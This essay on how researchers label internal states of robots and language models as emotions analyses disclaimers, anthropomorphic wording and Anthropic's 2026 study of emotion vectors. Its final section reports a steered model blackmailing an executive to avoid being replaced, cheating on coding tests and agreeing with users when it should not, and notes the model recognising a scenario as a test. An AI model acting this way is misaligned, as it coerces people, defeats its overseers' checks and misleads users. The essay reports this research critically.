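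The state and its implementation are easy to describe. Hate in EBDI is a running record about one particular agent, and explicit rules update it. The label has some justification, since hatred is directed at somebody and changes how we treat them, and an EBDI agent uses its hate to decide whether to believe another agent and whether to lie to it. Scheutz also asks how the state differs from others with the same label. Human hatred differs in that it has many causes besides false information, and a few true statements may do nothing to reduce it.

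The case is weakest on Scheutz's last question, why this implementation really produces hate. "Distrust" would describe the record at least as well, because only false information increases it. Jiang and colleagues reported that, in a world with one liar and one truth-teller, agents with these emotions covered more holes than agents without them. That is a sensible result about keeping track of who lies, whether the record is called hate or distrust.

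Scheutz asks this last question because designers tend to copy a broad causal description of an emotion and leave out the details. A designer might read that disappointment leads to sadness, and build a machine with two states and a transition from one to the other. A disappointed person might not become sad if she learned that the bad news was a mistake, but the machine would become "sad" anyway unless its designer had thought of that case.

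This criticism is in some tension with the rest of the proposal. Defining emotions by function means ignoring many details so that insects and robots can qualify, but Scheutz also warns that the missing details may be crucial. Someone has to specify the class of architectures to settle which details matter. Until then, a designer can dismiss any further detail a critic asks for as unnecessary.

### Sorting systems and writing them in a common notation

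Scheuring and Agah ask ten questions that overlap with Scheutz's, but they use them to classify systems rather than to challenge the labels. From more than 50 papers, they kept those that described an actual system, simulation or architecture. They adapted eight of the questions from a scheme that psychologists use to compare theories of emotion. The other two are about where the system's emotions come from and whether they improve its performance. Scheuring and Agah then matched each system to the closest of five groups of theories. They placed six of the 14 systems in the "functional and cognitive" group and two in each of the other four groups.

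The answers to their first question, what distinguishes an emotion from a non-emotion, vary by system. In EMOBOT, the contrast is with drives; in a robot head named Samuel, it is with actions and speech; and in another robot, it is with personalities. EBDI separates emotions from beliefs, desires and intentions, but by Scheuring and Agah's account it uses "desires" for the methods of fulfilling intentions, nearly the reverse of Rao and Georgeff's usage. The line between emotion and motivation is thus only one of several that designers have drawn.

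Putting two systems in the same group does little to show whether they are comparable. Scheuring and Agah place both AIBO and EMOBOT under "feeling theory", which they interpret as having six basic emotions that are either on or off, but EMOBOT has four emotions, each with 256 possible values. They also assign a theory to a conversation program that detects its users' emotions but has none of its own.

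These systems are evidently hard to classify. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* sorts emotions by what causes them, what type they are, and what they do. It lists EMOBOT among systems whose emotions change the reward, and later among those whose emotions have no effect on learning or behaviour, which can't both be true of the same version of the robot.

In *Comparing three computational models of affect*, Bosse, Gratch and colleagues (2010) examined fewer systems in more detail. The three models, CoMERG, EMA and I-PEFiCADM, concern how an agent generates and regulates affect. According to *Coppélius' concoction*, a journal article on the same comparison, they partly overlap and otherwise complement one another. This kind of analysis can meet the second condition by showing which parts of the models correspond, but determining which model is more accurate where they differ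 requires a common test.

Several researchers have suggested writing models in a shared formal language. *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* argues that appraisal theories are too vague to implement directly, so it is hard to check whether a program follows its theory correctly. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, propose stating theories in set theory or logic, separately from any program. They also recommend building models on general architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which researchers already use to simulate thinking. This would help with Scheutz's problem, because two models of fear built on Soar would at least share most of their components.

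A more modest approach is EmotionML, a format in which programs can record and exchange descriptions of emotions. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted it as a standard in 2014. The writer of a file declares which vocabulary its terms come from, either a published list or a new one the writer defines. If two files record anger at 0.7, a reader can check whether "anger" belongs to the same list in each.

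That would expose some of the inconsistency Scheutz complained about, but it would not make AIBO and EMOBOT comparable, because both could declare the same vocabulary and still compute anger from different variables. The format has places for emotion categories, dimensions such as arousal, appraisals and action tendencies, but no separate place for drives. Someone who shares Frijda's view could record a readiness to flee as part of an emotion, but would have to record hunger elsewhere or in a vocabulary of their own.

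None of these notations helps if the original paper doesn't explain how the system works. The reinforcement-learning survey reports that the details of an implementation often could not be worked out. Smith (2023), on emotional characters in games, likewise finds that poor documentation makes models hard to reuse or compare.

### Testing rival equations on people

In *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (2009), Gratch, Marsella, Wang and Stankovic gave competing models the same test. Many models calculate how strong an emotion is from the probability of reaching a goal and its *utility*, meaning how much reaching it matters to the agent. But the models combine the two differently and can make opposite predictions.

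Suppose winning has a utility of 10 for a player, and her chance of winning rises from 50% to 80% and then to 90%. If hope is utility times probability, her hope rises from 8 after the first change to 9 after the second. If hope is utility times the latest change in probability, it falls from 3 to 1.

Gratch and colleagues recruited 107 people to play the board game Battleship for money and used the data from 101. The opponent worked for the researchers, watched the player's board through a hidden camera, and controlled who won, but players believed the opponent was another participant. At the start, middle and end of the game, players rated their joy, sadness, hope and fear from 0 to 100, along with how likely they were to win. The researchers then fitted the rival equations to the averages for four groups of players, who differed in how much they wanted to win.

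The *expected utility* equation, which multiplies utility by probability, fitted best. The table shows the share of the variation in these averages explained by this equation and by one that adds utility and probability.

| Emotion | Expected utility | Adding the two |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 80% | 77% |
| Sadness | 83% | 69% |
| Hope | 93% | 60% |
| Fear | 92% | 30% |

The equation based on changes in probability did worse than guessing the average every time. The results favoured EMA, one of the models that Bosse and colleagues compared, and counted against Cathexis, an additive model. The test did not depend on whether a model treats emotions as a kind of motivation, as Cathexis does. The models were comparable because each had an equation for the strength of an emotion that could be checked against people's ratings.

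Even for this comparison, the researchers had to ask the creator of one model, FLAME, whether it added the two quantities or multiplied them, because the published descriptions were unclear. They also tested general forms of the equations, with adjustable constants, so the result does not show how well Cathexis itself would have predicted the players' ratings.

The fit was to group averages, which vary less than individuals do, and the evidence for joy and sadness was mixed. A separate analysis suggested that both change sharply once the outcome is certain, as EMA assumes. Other studies have found that changes in probability do predict people's reactions to simple gambles, whose result comes all at once. The researchers suspect that the rule works badly when a situation unfolds gradually, because it is unclear which earlier moment to measure the change from.

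### Is performance all that matters?

An engineer might object that we don't need this matched vocabulary. To find out whether emotions are useful to robots, we can build one with emotions and one without, and see which does better.

Gadanho and Hallam did much of the early work of this kind. *Robot Learning Driven by Emotions* describes a simulated robot with a neural network for its emotions. These emotions depended on the robot's perception of the world, influenced that perception, and provided the reward from which the robot learned. An earlier paper, *Emotion-triggered Learning for Autonomous Robots* (1998), suggests that emotions can help detect which events are relevant to learning. According to the reinforcement-learning survey, the robot with emotions earned a higher average reward and avoided collisions better.

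These results are real, but it is hard to say what they are evidence for. Removing the emotions from such a robot also removes its source of reward, so the comparison depends on what replaces that source. A researcher would have to remove the emotions' functions one at a time to find out which one helps.

"Emotion" also meant something different in Gadanho's next system. In *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, Gadanho (2003) tested an architecture with separate emotional and cognitive systems. The survey lists happiness, sadness, fear and anger for the earlier robot, but only a single level of well-being for this one. Better performance by the later system would not have shown that a single level of well-being works better than four emotions, because the rest of the design had also changed.

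Other experiments gave the emotional agent an unfair advantage. Some agents in the survey receive a bonus for "motivational relevance", which Sequeira and colleagues calculated as:

relevance = 1 / (1 + estimated distance to the goal)

The bonus is 1/5 four steps from the goal and 1/2 one step away, so it helps the agent tell where to go. The survey notes that the agents without emotions had no access to this estimate of distance, either here or in a similar study by Marinier and Laird. A fairer test would give both agents the distance and see whether the emotional one still did better. Otherwise, the experiment may show only that knowing the distance to the goal helps.

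The engineer's proposal also requires a common task, but most researchers designed their own, and the survey found none who had borrowed a test scenario from another emotion study or from reinforcement learning more generally. *Computational Models of Emotion and Cognition* (Lin, Spraragen and Zyda, 2012) had already listed standard criteria for evaluating models as an open problem. In several systems, the emotions are only studied or displayed and have no effect on learning or behaviour. Removing them would not change performance, though a robot that shows when it is struggling might still be easier to teach.

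Sloman warns that similar behaviour can hide very different processing. Two robots might score equally well on the same task, reaching their chargers every time, while one plans a route and the other uses a separate learned response for every corner of the building. Blocking a corridor could reveal the difference, so a wide enough range of tasks would answer part of this objection. But a tester would have to know the difference might exist before thinking to block the corridor, and that requires some description of the architectures.

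Performance may well be enough for someone who only wants a robot that keeps its battery charged, and that person doesn't need to call any part of the controller an emotion. The word matters if someone claims that *fear* improved the score, or that we can learn something about fear in animals from the robot. A score can't support either claim by itself, because renaming the "fear" variable would leave the score unchanged.

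## What happens when researchers disclaim the human sense but keep the human word?

Renaming a robot's "fear" variable leaves its score unchanged, but it may change what people think the score shows. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) proposed a test for programmers based on this difference. He criticised, among other things, the *wishful mnemonic*, a label that names what the programmer hopes a piece of code does. He said his criticism of AI researchers was very harsh, though he expected that people in other fields had equally bad faults.

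The page *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's main example, taken from a paper by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. McDermott says that someone who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He should instead call the loop G0034, McDermott says, and see whether he can still convince anybody that it does some part of what "understand" means.

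In another of McDermott's examples, programmers of the time represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same paper, points out that the HAPPINESS symbol contains nothing but a suggestive English name. If we rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, as McDermott suggests, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive. The essay then replaces the remaining names too, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell that this was about happiness.

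### Renaming SADNESS

Suppose a robot's program contains the rule "if goal blocked, raise SADNESS". If we replace the names with arbitrary symbols, the rule becomes "if G0012, raise G0047". What we can learn from this depends on the rest of the program.

In one version, the only other line that uses G0047 prints its value on a screen, so the robot has a counter that goes up whenever some condition holds. In another version, G0047 slows the robot down and makes it less likely to start new errands. Its value fades over several minutes and drops sharply when a person helps. A reader can still trace this behavior after the renaming, and could argue that the state resembles sadness in those respects.

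The condition needs renaming too, because "goal blocked" is a psychological description. In the code, it may mean only that the wheels have turned for five seconds without moving the robot. People whose goals are blocked often get angry, so the programmer could have written ANGER instead of SADNESS. In the version with the counter, ANGER would be no worse a name, so nothing justified choosing SADNESS. In the other version, ANGER would be a poor name for something that makes the robot slow and less likely to start things.

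Renaming a state cannot show that it is *not* sadness. Replacing every term in a neuroscience textbook with a meaningless symbol would not stop people from being sad. McDermott presumes the programmer guilty "until proven innocent", which still allows the programmer to show that a label is justified. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a commentary written 33 years after McDermott's original, Ireson-Paine makes the stronger claim that programs will never understand language, or at least not as a human does, so programmers should not infer otherwise from their labels. Whether or not that is true, the renaming test can't establish it.

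If we rename the anger unit in Breazeal's robot, the robot will still pull the same face, and a carer who has never seen the code will still think it looks angry. The renaming test therefore casts doubt only on the claim that the robot *has* an emotion, not on the claim that it displays one.

### How a definition turns into a conclusion about animals

Scheutz's complaint was that researchers disown the human sense of a word and then rely on it. An invented paper shows how this can happen:

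1. The researchers define "fear" as a number that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. They add that they don't mean human or animal fear.
2. They find that robots with this number learn to avoid collisions sooner than robots without it.
3. They conclude that fear speeds up learning, and suggest that this is why animals evolved it.

The conclusion is about what animals have, although the experiment was only about the number. Philosophers call this mistake *equivocation*, where an argument seems valid only because a word changes meaning halfway through. If we call the number G0047 instead of "fear", the last step becomes "G0047 speeds up learning, so animals evolved fear", and the gap is obvious. The disclaimer may make the gap harder to notice, because readers who saw the researchers being careful on the first page may assume they were also careful on the last.

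The researchers could fill the gap by adding the premise that animal fear and their number both register danger before harm occurs, and that this early warning speeds up learning. Readers could then ask whether fear in animals works that way. Scheutz allows such an argument, since he does not object to borrowing words for mental states if people keep the difference in mind.

A similar switch can happen without any definition. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, discuss tests for whether a language model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Researchers may look for expressions of discomfort or hesitation in the model's text. But developers often train models to write like humans, so the model may have learned to produce such expressions whatever is going on inside it. "Discomfort" correctly describes the tone of the text,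 but researchers would need a separate argument to treat that tone as a sign of internal conflict.

### Disclaiming experience, mechanism or function

Researchers who write "We do not mean human emotions" may be talking about what the machine feels, how its state works, or what the state does, and each of these disclaimers rules out different conclusions.

| What the author disclaims | Example | A conclusion it blocks | A conclusion it leaves open |
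|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | "We do not claim that the robot feels sad" | The robot suffers when it gets stuck | The robot will slow down and seek help |
| Mechanism | "The state does not work like sadness in the brain" | The robot shows how the brain produces sadness | The state does a similar job to sadness |
| Function | "The state does not do what sadness does for people" | The robot will behave as a sad person would | The robot looks sad |

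The invented paper on fear shows why it matters which disclaimer researchers make. If they disclaim experience, they can still conclude that fear evolved because it speeds up learning, since that conclusion is about what fear does. They can also draw it if they disclaim mechanism, unless the benefit for learning depends on details that the robot lacks. Only disclaiming function would clearly block the conclusion, but it would also remove most of their reason for calling the number "fear".

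Saying that a machine's emotions work by a different mechanism from human ones leaves open whether the machine feels anything. Some philosophers think that a state's role determines whether it is conscious, so a robot with very different machinery might still feel something if its states had the right role. Others think that the biology matters, and they would conclude from the same disclaimer that the robot feels nothing.

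Declining to claim that a robot has experiences is different from denying that it does. A researcher who writes "we make no claim about experience" leaves the question open, so she can't say that the robot suffers or assure anyone that it doesn't. To give that assurance, she would have to claim that the robot feels nothing, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Breazeal, Reilly and Arkin

In her 1998 abstract, Breazeal drops the quotation marks used in her title when she discusses the emotions and drives of human infants. The punctuation separates the robot's states from the infant's, but readers can't tell from it whether the states differ in experience, mechanism or function.

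Her argument for modelling the robot on an infant still holds whatever she disclaims about its emotions, unless she disclaims their function. The design works only if people respond to the robot's expressions roughly as they respond to a baby's. The robot doesn't have to feel anything or have anything like a baby's brain. The argument also keeps to one sense of "emotion", because it relies throughout on how the carer responds.

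*Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) no longer uses the quotation marks. Its abstract refers to the robot's emotion models and describes their scientific basis. This is weak evidence that Breazeal changed her view of what the robot had, because a model of emotion need not have emotions, and the title may also cover the emotions of the people who meet the robot. The two papers do show how easily a disclaimer made with quotation marks can disappear from one paper to the next.

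Bender and Inie (2026) put quotation marks in the title of *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* to signal that they reject the term, whereas Breazeal used them for a term she was borrowing. They argue that describing these systems in human terms risks hiding important limitations. They object to calling such a system a friend or an empathetic ear, and also to saying that it makes mistakes or answers questions. Some of these expressions are more misleading than others. "Empathetic" suggests that the system shares the user's feelings, but a program that prints "Paris" when someone types a question about the capital of France has answered it in an ordinary sense that depends only on function.

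Scott Reilly, who worked on animated characters, is Scheutz's main example of a researcher who cites psychology and then departs from it. In 1992, Reilly and Joseph Bates based a program called Em on a well-known theory by the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, and used it for a simulated cat named Lyotard. According to a passage Scheutz quotes, the program differs from the theory in several ways that "seemed useful or necessary". In his 1996 dissertation, Reilly surveys psychological and philosophical views of emotion. He grants that one idea "may be sound psychology", but chooses an explicit emotion system instead because it gives artists more direct control over their characters.

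Scheutz's charge that such authors depart covertly from their sources is unfair to Reilly, who acknowledges the departure in both passages. He says, in effect, that his characters don't produce emotions in the way the psychology he cites would suggest. This does little to undermine his work, since his aim was to help artists. When he writes about the "emotions" of characters, he may also mean no more than a novelist would, and novelists aren't expected to prove that their characters feel anything.

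Keeping the word becomes a problem if someone argues that a character must have emotions because it is believable. Scheutz says that some authors seem to imply this and cites Reilly's dissertation, but he does not quote a passage in which Reilly says it. The quoted sentences show that Reilly used the word freely after setting the psychology aside, but not that he drew a conclusion that depends on the human sense.

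Arkin prefers the term "motivation" but still describes "motivational/emotional models" and emotional behaviour in robots. He complains that "emotion" is vague, but readers can't tell from that which conclusions about the robots they should avoid. He also recalls once joking, in a line adapted from a Supreme Court justice, that we can't define emotion but know it when we see it. This would be a poor test for robots, because designers can build a robot to show whatever people are looking for.

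### When borrowing is safe

Scientists often borrow everyday words without causing confusion. In physics, the work done on an object is the force applied to it multiplied by the distance it moves in the direction of the force. A man who holds a heavy suitcase still for ten minutes does no work on it, though he will be tired. No physicist would infer from this that he could hold it all day. Physicists draw conclusions about work from its definition, and use facts about his muscles to judge how tired he is.

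John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended psychological words for machines in his 1979 paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He argued that we may say a machine has beliefs or wants if this conveys the same information about the machine as about a person, and that saying so is useful if it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. He applied this even to a thermostat, which he said could believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. Someone who knows that the thermostat "believes" the room is too cold can predict that it will switch on the heating.

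The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that a theory of mind should start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. McCarthy could reply that he was ascribing only very simple beliefs, but Searle would reject this because he thinks a thermostat has no beliefs, even simple ones. They disagree about what a belief is, so learning more about thermostats would not settle the dispute.

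McCarthy's test is stricter for emotions than the thermostat example suggests. If we hear that a colleague is sad, we expect her to be less active for a while, to take a gloomier view of unrelated things, and perhaps to cheer up in company. The SADNESS counter that only appears on a screen supports none of these expectations, so "sad" does not convey the same information about that robot as it does about her. The version that slows down and responds to help supports a few. McCarthy also thought mental descriptions are most useful for systems whose structure we know only in part. We can read every line of a short program, so calling its counter "sadness" adds very little.

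The philosopher Carrie Figdor went further than McCarthy in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She argues that biologists can be speaking literally when they say that fruit flies decide or that neurons anticipate. Part of her case is that the same mathematical models can describe these processes in people and in other organisms. In one model of decision-making, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so harder choices take longer. If the model fits both a person and a fly, she sees no good reason to call the person's decision real and the fly's metaphorical. In her view, human decisions don't become the standard for all others just because people once used the word only for humans.

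Figdor's argument would allow a researcher to drop the disclaimer, but only after showing that the machine and the human share the relevant structure. Her main examples are cognitive terms such as "decide" and "prefer", and it is harder to say what structure a machine would have to share with humans for "fear" or "hope" to apply. In the Battleship experiment, the equation that best fitted players' hope multiplied the value of an outcome by its probability. A chess program may do the same calculation, but few people would conclude that it hopes to win. The equation also leaves out hope's effects on what people attend to and how long they persist.

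A more practical defence is that human words give researchers ideas. Ibrahim and Cheng, who want the field to rely less on such thinking, grant this. They credit it with helping to produce *chain-of-thought prompting*, which improves a language model's performance on complex tasks by telling it to solve a problem step by step. But they also cite evidence that examples made of random pieces of text can help as much, which suggests that the method may work for some reason other than the model reasoning as people do. A comparison with people can therefore lead researchers to a useful technique without correctly explaining why it works.

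Borrowing a psychological word is safe if every conclusion still follows when we replace the word with its technical definition. If a conclusion doesn't follow, the author needs to state and defend a premise that links the technical sense to the human one. The author also has to use the word in the same restricted sense in the title, abstract and conclusion, because many people will read only those parts.

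These conditions are easier to meet in physics than in AI. A reader who learns that a man standing with a suitcase does no "work" soon notices that the word doesn't have its everyday meaning. But a robot with a "fear" variable backs away from things as a frightened animal would, so its behavior doesn't alert readers that the technical sense is different.

### Do people mean it when they say a robot is happy?

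Disclaimers would hardly be necessary if people already understood psychological words in some special sense when applying them to machines. Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed people series of pictures of a humanoid robot called iCub. Participants moved a slider towards the description they found more plausible, either a mechanical one (for example, that iCub sorts cubes by colour) or a psychological one (that it would like to keep a cube). Nearly half favoured the psychological descriptions, though responses overall leaned somewhat towards the mechanical ones.

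In studies by Huebner (2010) and by Stuart and Kneer (2021), participants were much more willing to say that robots "know" or "believe" things than that they have desires, pain or happiness. Wang and Krumhuber (2018) described robots that could all learn movements from a demonstrator and adjust them. They told participants that a robot could therefore either work as a salesperson or keep lonely people company. Participants were more likely to reject the idea that the robot had emotions when its job was sales, even though its described abilities were the same.

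One explanation is that "know" and "decide" keep their ordinary meaning when people apply them to robots, but "happy" does not. On this view, people who call a robot happy are expressing their own empathy with it rather than describing it. That would explain why a companion robot seems more emotional than a salesperson. But people could instead empathise with a robot because they already think it has feelings. The stories in the studies by Huebner and by Stuart and Kneer also described the robots' cognitive abilities and gave participants little reason to empathise, so participants may have had more evidence of knowledge than of happiness.

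If a robot's job affects what people believe about its emotions, a disclaimer about its mechanism might do little to change those beliefs. A reader could accept that a companion robot works nothing like a brain and still assume that it enjoys company. But these participants were ordinary people reading short descriptions, and researchers reading a technical paper may be more careful.

### How common is human-like language in AI papers?

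Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, devised a measure that computes how human a sentence makes something sound. A program hides a phrase such as "the model" and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun would best fill the gap. The score is:

A = log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

Suppose the hidden phrase comes from "The model struggles with long texts". If the program gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" a probability of 2%, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. A score of zero means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a negative score means "it" is more likely.

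Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to the abstracts of 601,964 preprints in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and to 55,185 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. The average score rose over time in both collections. Papers that mention language models scored higher than other papers, and news headlines scored higher than the abstracts of the papers they reported. Among the ten largest subject categories of preprints, the score rose only within machine learning. Part of the overall increase therefore comes from the growing number of machine learning papers rather than from a change in how everyone writes.

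To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Sentences they judged human-like were significantly more likely to have an above-average score. However, the average score in the random sample was −3.28, at which "it" is about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun, so a sentence can score well above average and still not sound very human.

Ibrahim and Cheng adapted the measure to count the abstracts that have at least one sentence with a score above zero.

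| Collection | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those that mention large language models | Over 40% | 48% |
| ACL Anthology, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The ACL figures come from a different collection, so they can't be combined with the others into one long trend. The count also depends on how often an abstract mentions a model. If each sentence that mentions a model had a 10% chance of making it sound human, an abstract with two such sentences would have a 19% chance of being counted, and one with five would have a 41% chance. If abstracts began mentioning their models more often, the total could therefore rise even though the style of each sentence stayed the same.

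These studies measure a broader habit than the one Scheutz described. Many of the typical verbs in high-scoring sentences, such as "learn", "decide" and "fool", have nothing to do with emotion. Cheng and colleagues found that high-scoring sentences contain more words related to affect, but "suffer" and "struggle" may only describe poor performance. Neither study counts how often researchers use "fear" or "desire" to name a component. The measure also can't distinguish a claim from a disclaimer. Cheng and colleagues list as high-scoring a sentence stating that large language models don't actually think. A paper that repeatedly denies that models think could therefore score as more human-like than one that never raises the subject.

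### Do human-like descriptions change what readers trust?

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like wording makes people trust a product more. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two legal recommendation systems, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one with human-like wording and one without. For each pair a participant saw, one product was randomly chosen to have the human-like description, and the other had the description without it. The participant then had to pick one of the two products.

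The table combines the results of two studies, which had 954 participants in total. Some participants chose the product they would trust for themselves, others chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and those in the first study answered both questions.

| Question | Chose the human-like description | Chose the other description | Share human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you trust yourself? | 2,544 | 2,441 | 51.0% |
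| Which would give better output? | 2,529 | 2,439 | 50.9% |

Neither result differs significantly from an even split. People preferred one style in some pairs, but the kind of wording doesn't explain this well. In the first study, the descriptions in which a system knows or believes things were all of recommender systems and personal assistants, and people chose them 56.5% of the time when asked about their own trust. In the second study, Inie and colleagues used this wording for tutoring and shopping products instead, and the share fell to 49.8%. Recommender systems and assistants now had wording about agency, such as "collect" and "choose", and people preferred the human-like versions of those. The effect, if it is real, seems to depend more on the type of product than on the type of human-like wording.

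Participants' comments help explain why the wording mattered so little. Many distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less harm. One participant would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. If the choice depends mainly on what happens when a product fails, changing a few verbs is unlikely to affect it.

The result counts against the simple worry that any human-like wording makes people trust a machine more. It is not evidence against the claim by Bender and Inie, who also worked on the experiment, that human-like words hide a system's limitations. People can misunderstand what a product does without trusting it more, and Inie and colleagues asked people which product they would choose, not what they thought it could do.

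The experiment also provides little evidence about emotion words. Its four kinds of human-like wording described a system as thinking, acting, communicating or having biological parts, but not as having emotions. The descriptions came from advertisements for invented products, so they contained no technical definitions or disclaimers. None of the experiments described here tests an emotion word in a research paper.

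Researchers could test whether these disclaimers work by writing several versions of an abstract about a robot that learns to avoid collisions. One version would call the robot's internal signal "fear", another would put the word in quotation marks, and others would keep the word but add a disclaimer of experience, mechanism or function. A final version would call it a "collision signal". Readers would then say whether the robot felt anything, how it would behave in a new situation, and whether the result told them anything about animals. If a disclaimer of experience works, readers who see it should be no more likely to think the robot feels something than readers of the "collision signal" version.

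The readers would have to include people who build such robots, because McDermott thought a wishful programmer mainly misleads himself. Inie and colleagues found no significant link between participants' knowledge of computers and the descriptions they preferred, but knowing about computers is different from having chosen the label and worked with it for years.

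## Do the "functional emotions" of language models repeat the problem?

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 exhibits "functional emotions". Unlike the robot builders of the 1990s, who chose a label and wrote code to go with it, nobody at Anthropic had written an emotion system. The researchers therefore had to search a trained network for something that might deserve the name.

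They define functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", which the model produces through its internal representations of emotion concepts. They claim that these patterns serve a similar function to human emotions, but say that the mechanisms may be quite different and that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience.

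### From stories to vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. They named the emotion in the instructions but told Claude not to use the word or its direct synonyms in the stories.

They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes for each word or part of a word. They averaged these over each story, skipping the opening, where the emotion might not be apparent yet, and then over all the stories for one emotion. Finally, they subtracted the average for all emotions:

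emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all emotions

If the activity were just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for the "desperate" stories and (3, 2) for all emotions, the "desperate" vector would be (2, 0). The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction by Claude. To reduce other unrelated influences, the researchers also removed the main directions in which activity varied during emotionally neutral dialogues.

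A vector made this way can serve as a measuring instrument. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies between prompts. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for the public, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose approached dangerous levels, while the "calm" vector became less active. Since the wording hardly changed, the vectors must respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

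The researchers can also add a vector to the model's activity while it processes text, which they call *steering*. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as the typical activity at that stage of the network, and a negative strength subtracts the vector. Steering lets them test whether a vector affects behaviour or merely accompanies it.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

For the preference test, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

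The more the model preferred an activity, the more active the "blissful" vector tended to be (a correlation of 0.71) and the less active the "hostile" vector (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

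These experiments show that the vectors affect the model's choices, but not how. The researchers added each vector, at a strength of 0.5, to the words describing an activity. This may make the activity seem more pleasant to the model without putting the model in anything like a blissful state. The model also never had to do what it chose, unlike the models in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

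The link between preference and pleasant emotions may not hold for other models either. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report that Anthropic published with that later model. In the system card's analysis of task preferences, the emotion vectors active on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43 across models) but inconsistently with *valence*, or how pleasant an emotion is (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the vectors tracked engagement rather than positive affect.

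The best-known results concern misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant at an invented company. From the emails, it learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. The researchers used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 here because the final version too readily recognises the scenario as a test and never blackmails in it.

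They found similar effects when they gave the model coding tasks whose tests it could not pass without cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" subtracted at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time with it added. Steering with "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to agree with users when it should not.

### An actor qualifies and a mouse does not

A functional emotion usually means a state that does what an emotion does, whether or not anyone feels it. Anthropic's definition covers different cases, because it requires that behaviour be modelled on humans who have the emotion and that a concept of the emotion guide it. An actor playing a desperate man meets both requirements even if he is calm, because he models his behaviour on desperate people and his idea of desperation guides the performance. A frightened mouse meets neither, because its behaviour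 isn't modelled on humans and it presumably has no concept of fear. Breazeal's robot fails the second, because its anger unit responds to its drives and doesn't represent anger in general.

Anthropic's public summary itself compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head. The character is the Assistant, the persona that answers users. On this account, the model learned about emotions by predicting human writing and uses that knowledge to predict what the Assistant would do next. This sensibly explains why a text predictor would represent desperation, but it describes how the model portrays an emotional character, which is not what a reader who knows only the usual sense of "functional emotion" will expect.

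In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists who study emotion, ask whether Claude's states serve the same functions as emotions in living things.

The psychologists conclude that the states fall short, and that the study found representations of emotion concepts. But Sofroniew and colleagues also interpret their results as representations of emotion concepts, so part of the disagreement is about what "functional emotion" means. The psychologists' reading comes close to the example of a misled reader that Scheutz lacked. It is understandable, though, because Sofroniew and colleagues themselves suggest that these mechanisms might guide the Assistant much as emotions help people regulate their behaviour.

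### Scheutz's five questions

The study answers the five questions that Scheutz would ask about any supposed emotion better than most of the robot papers did.

| Question | Answer in the Anthropic study | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of state is it? | An explicit definition, though readers may take the term in its wider sense | Good |
| Why does it deserve the label? | The vectors respond to fitting situations and often change behaviour in fitting ways | Fair |
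| How does it differ from other states with that label? | A list of specific differences from human emotion | Very good |
| How is it implemented? | A clear method for extracting vectors, but little on how they lead to particular actions | Fair |
| Why does this implementation really produce an emotion? | Causal tests that other explanations also fit | Weak |

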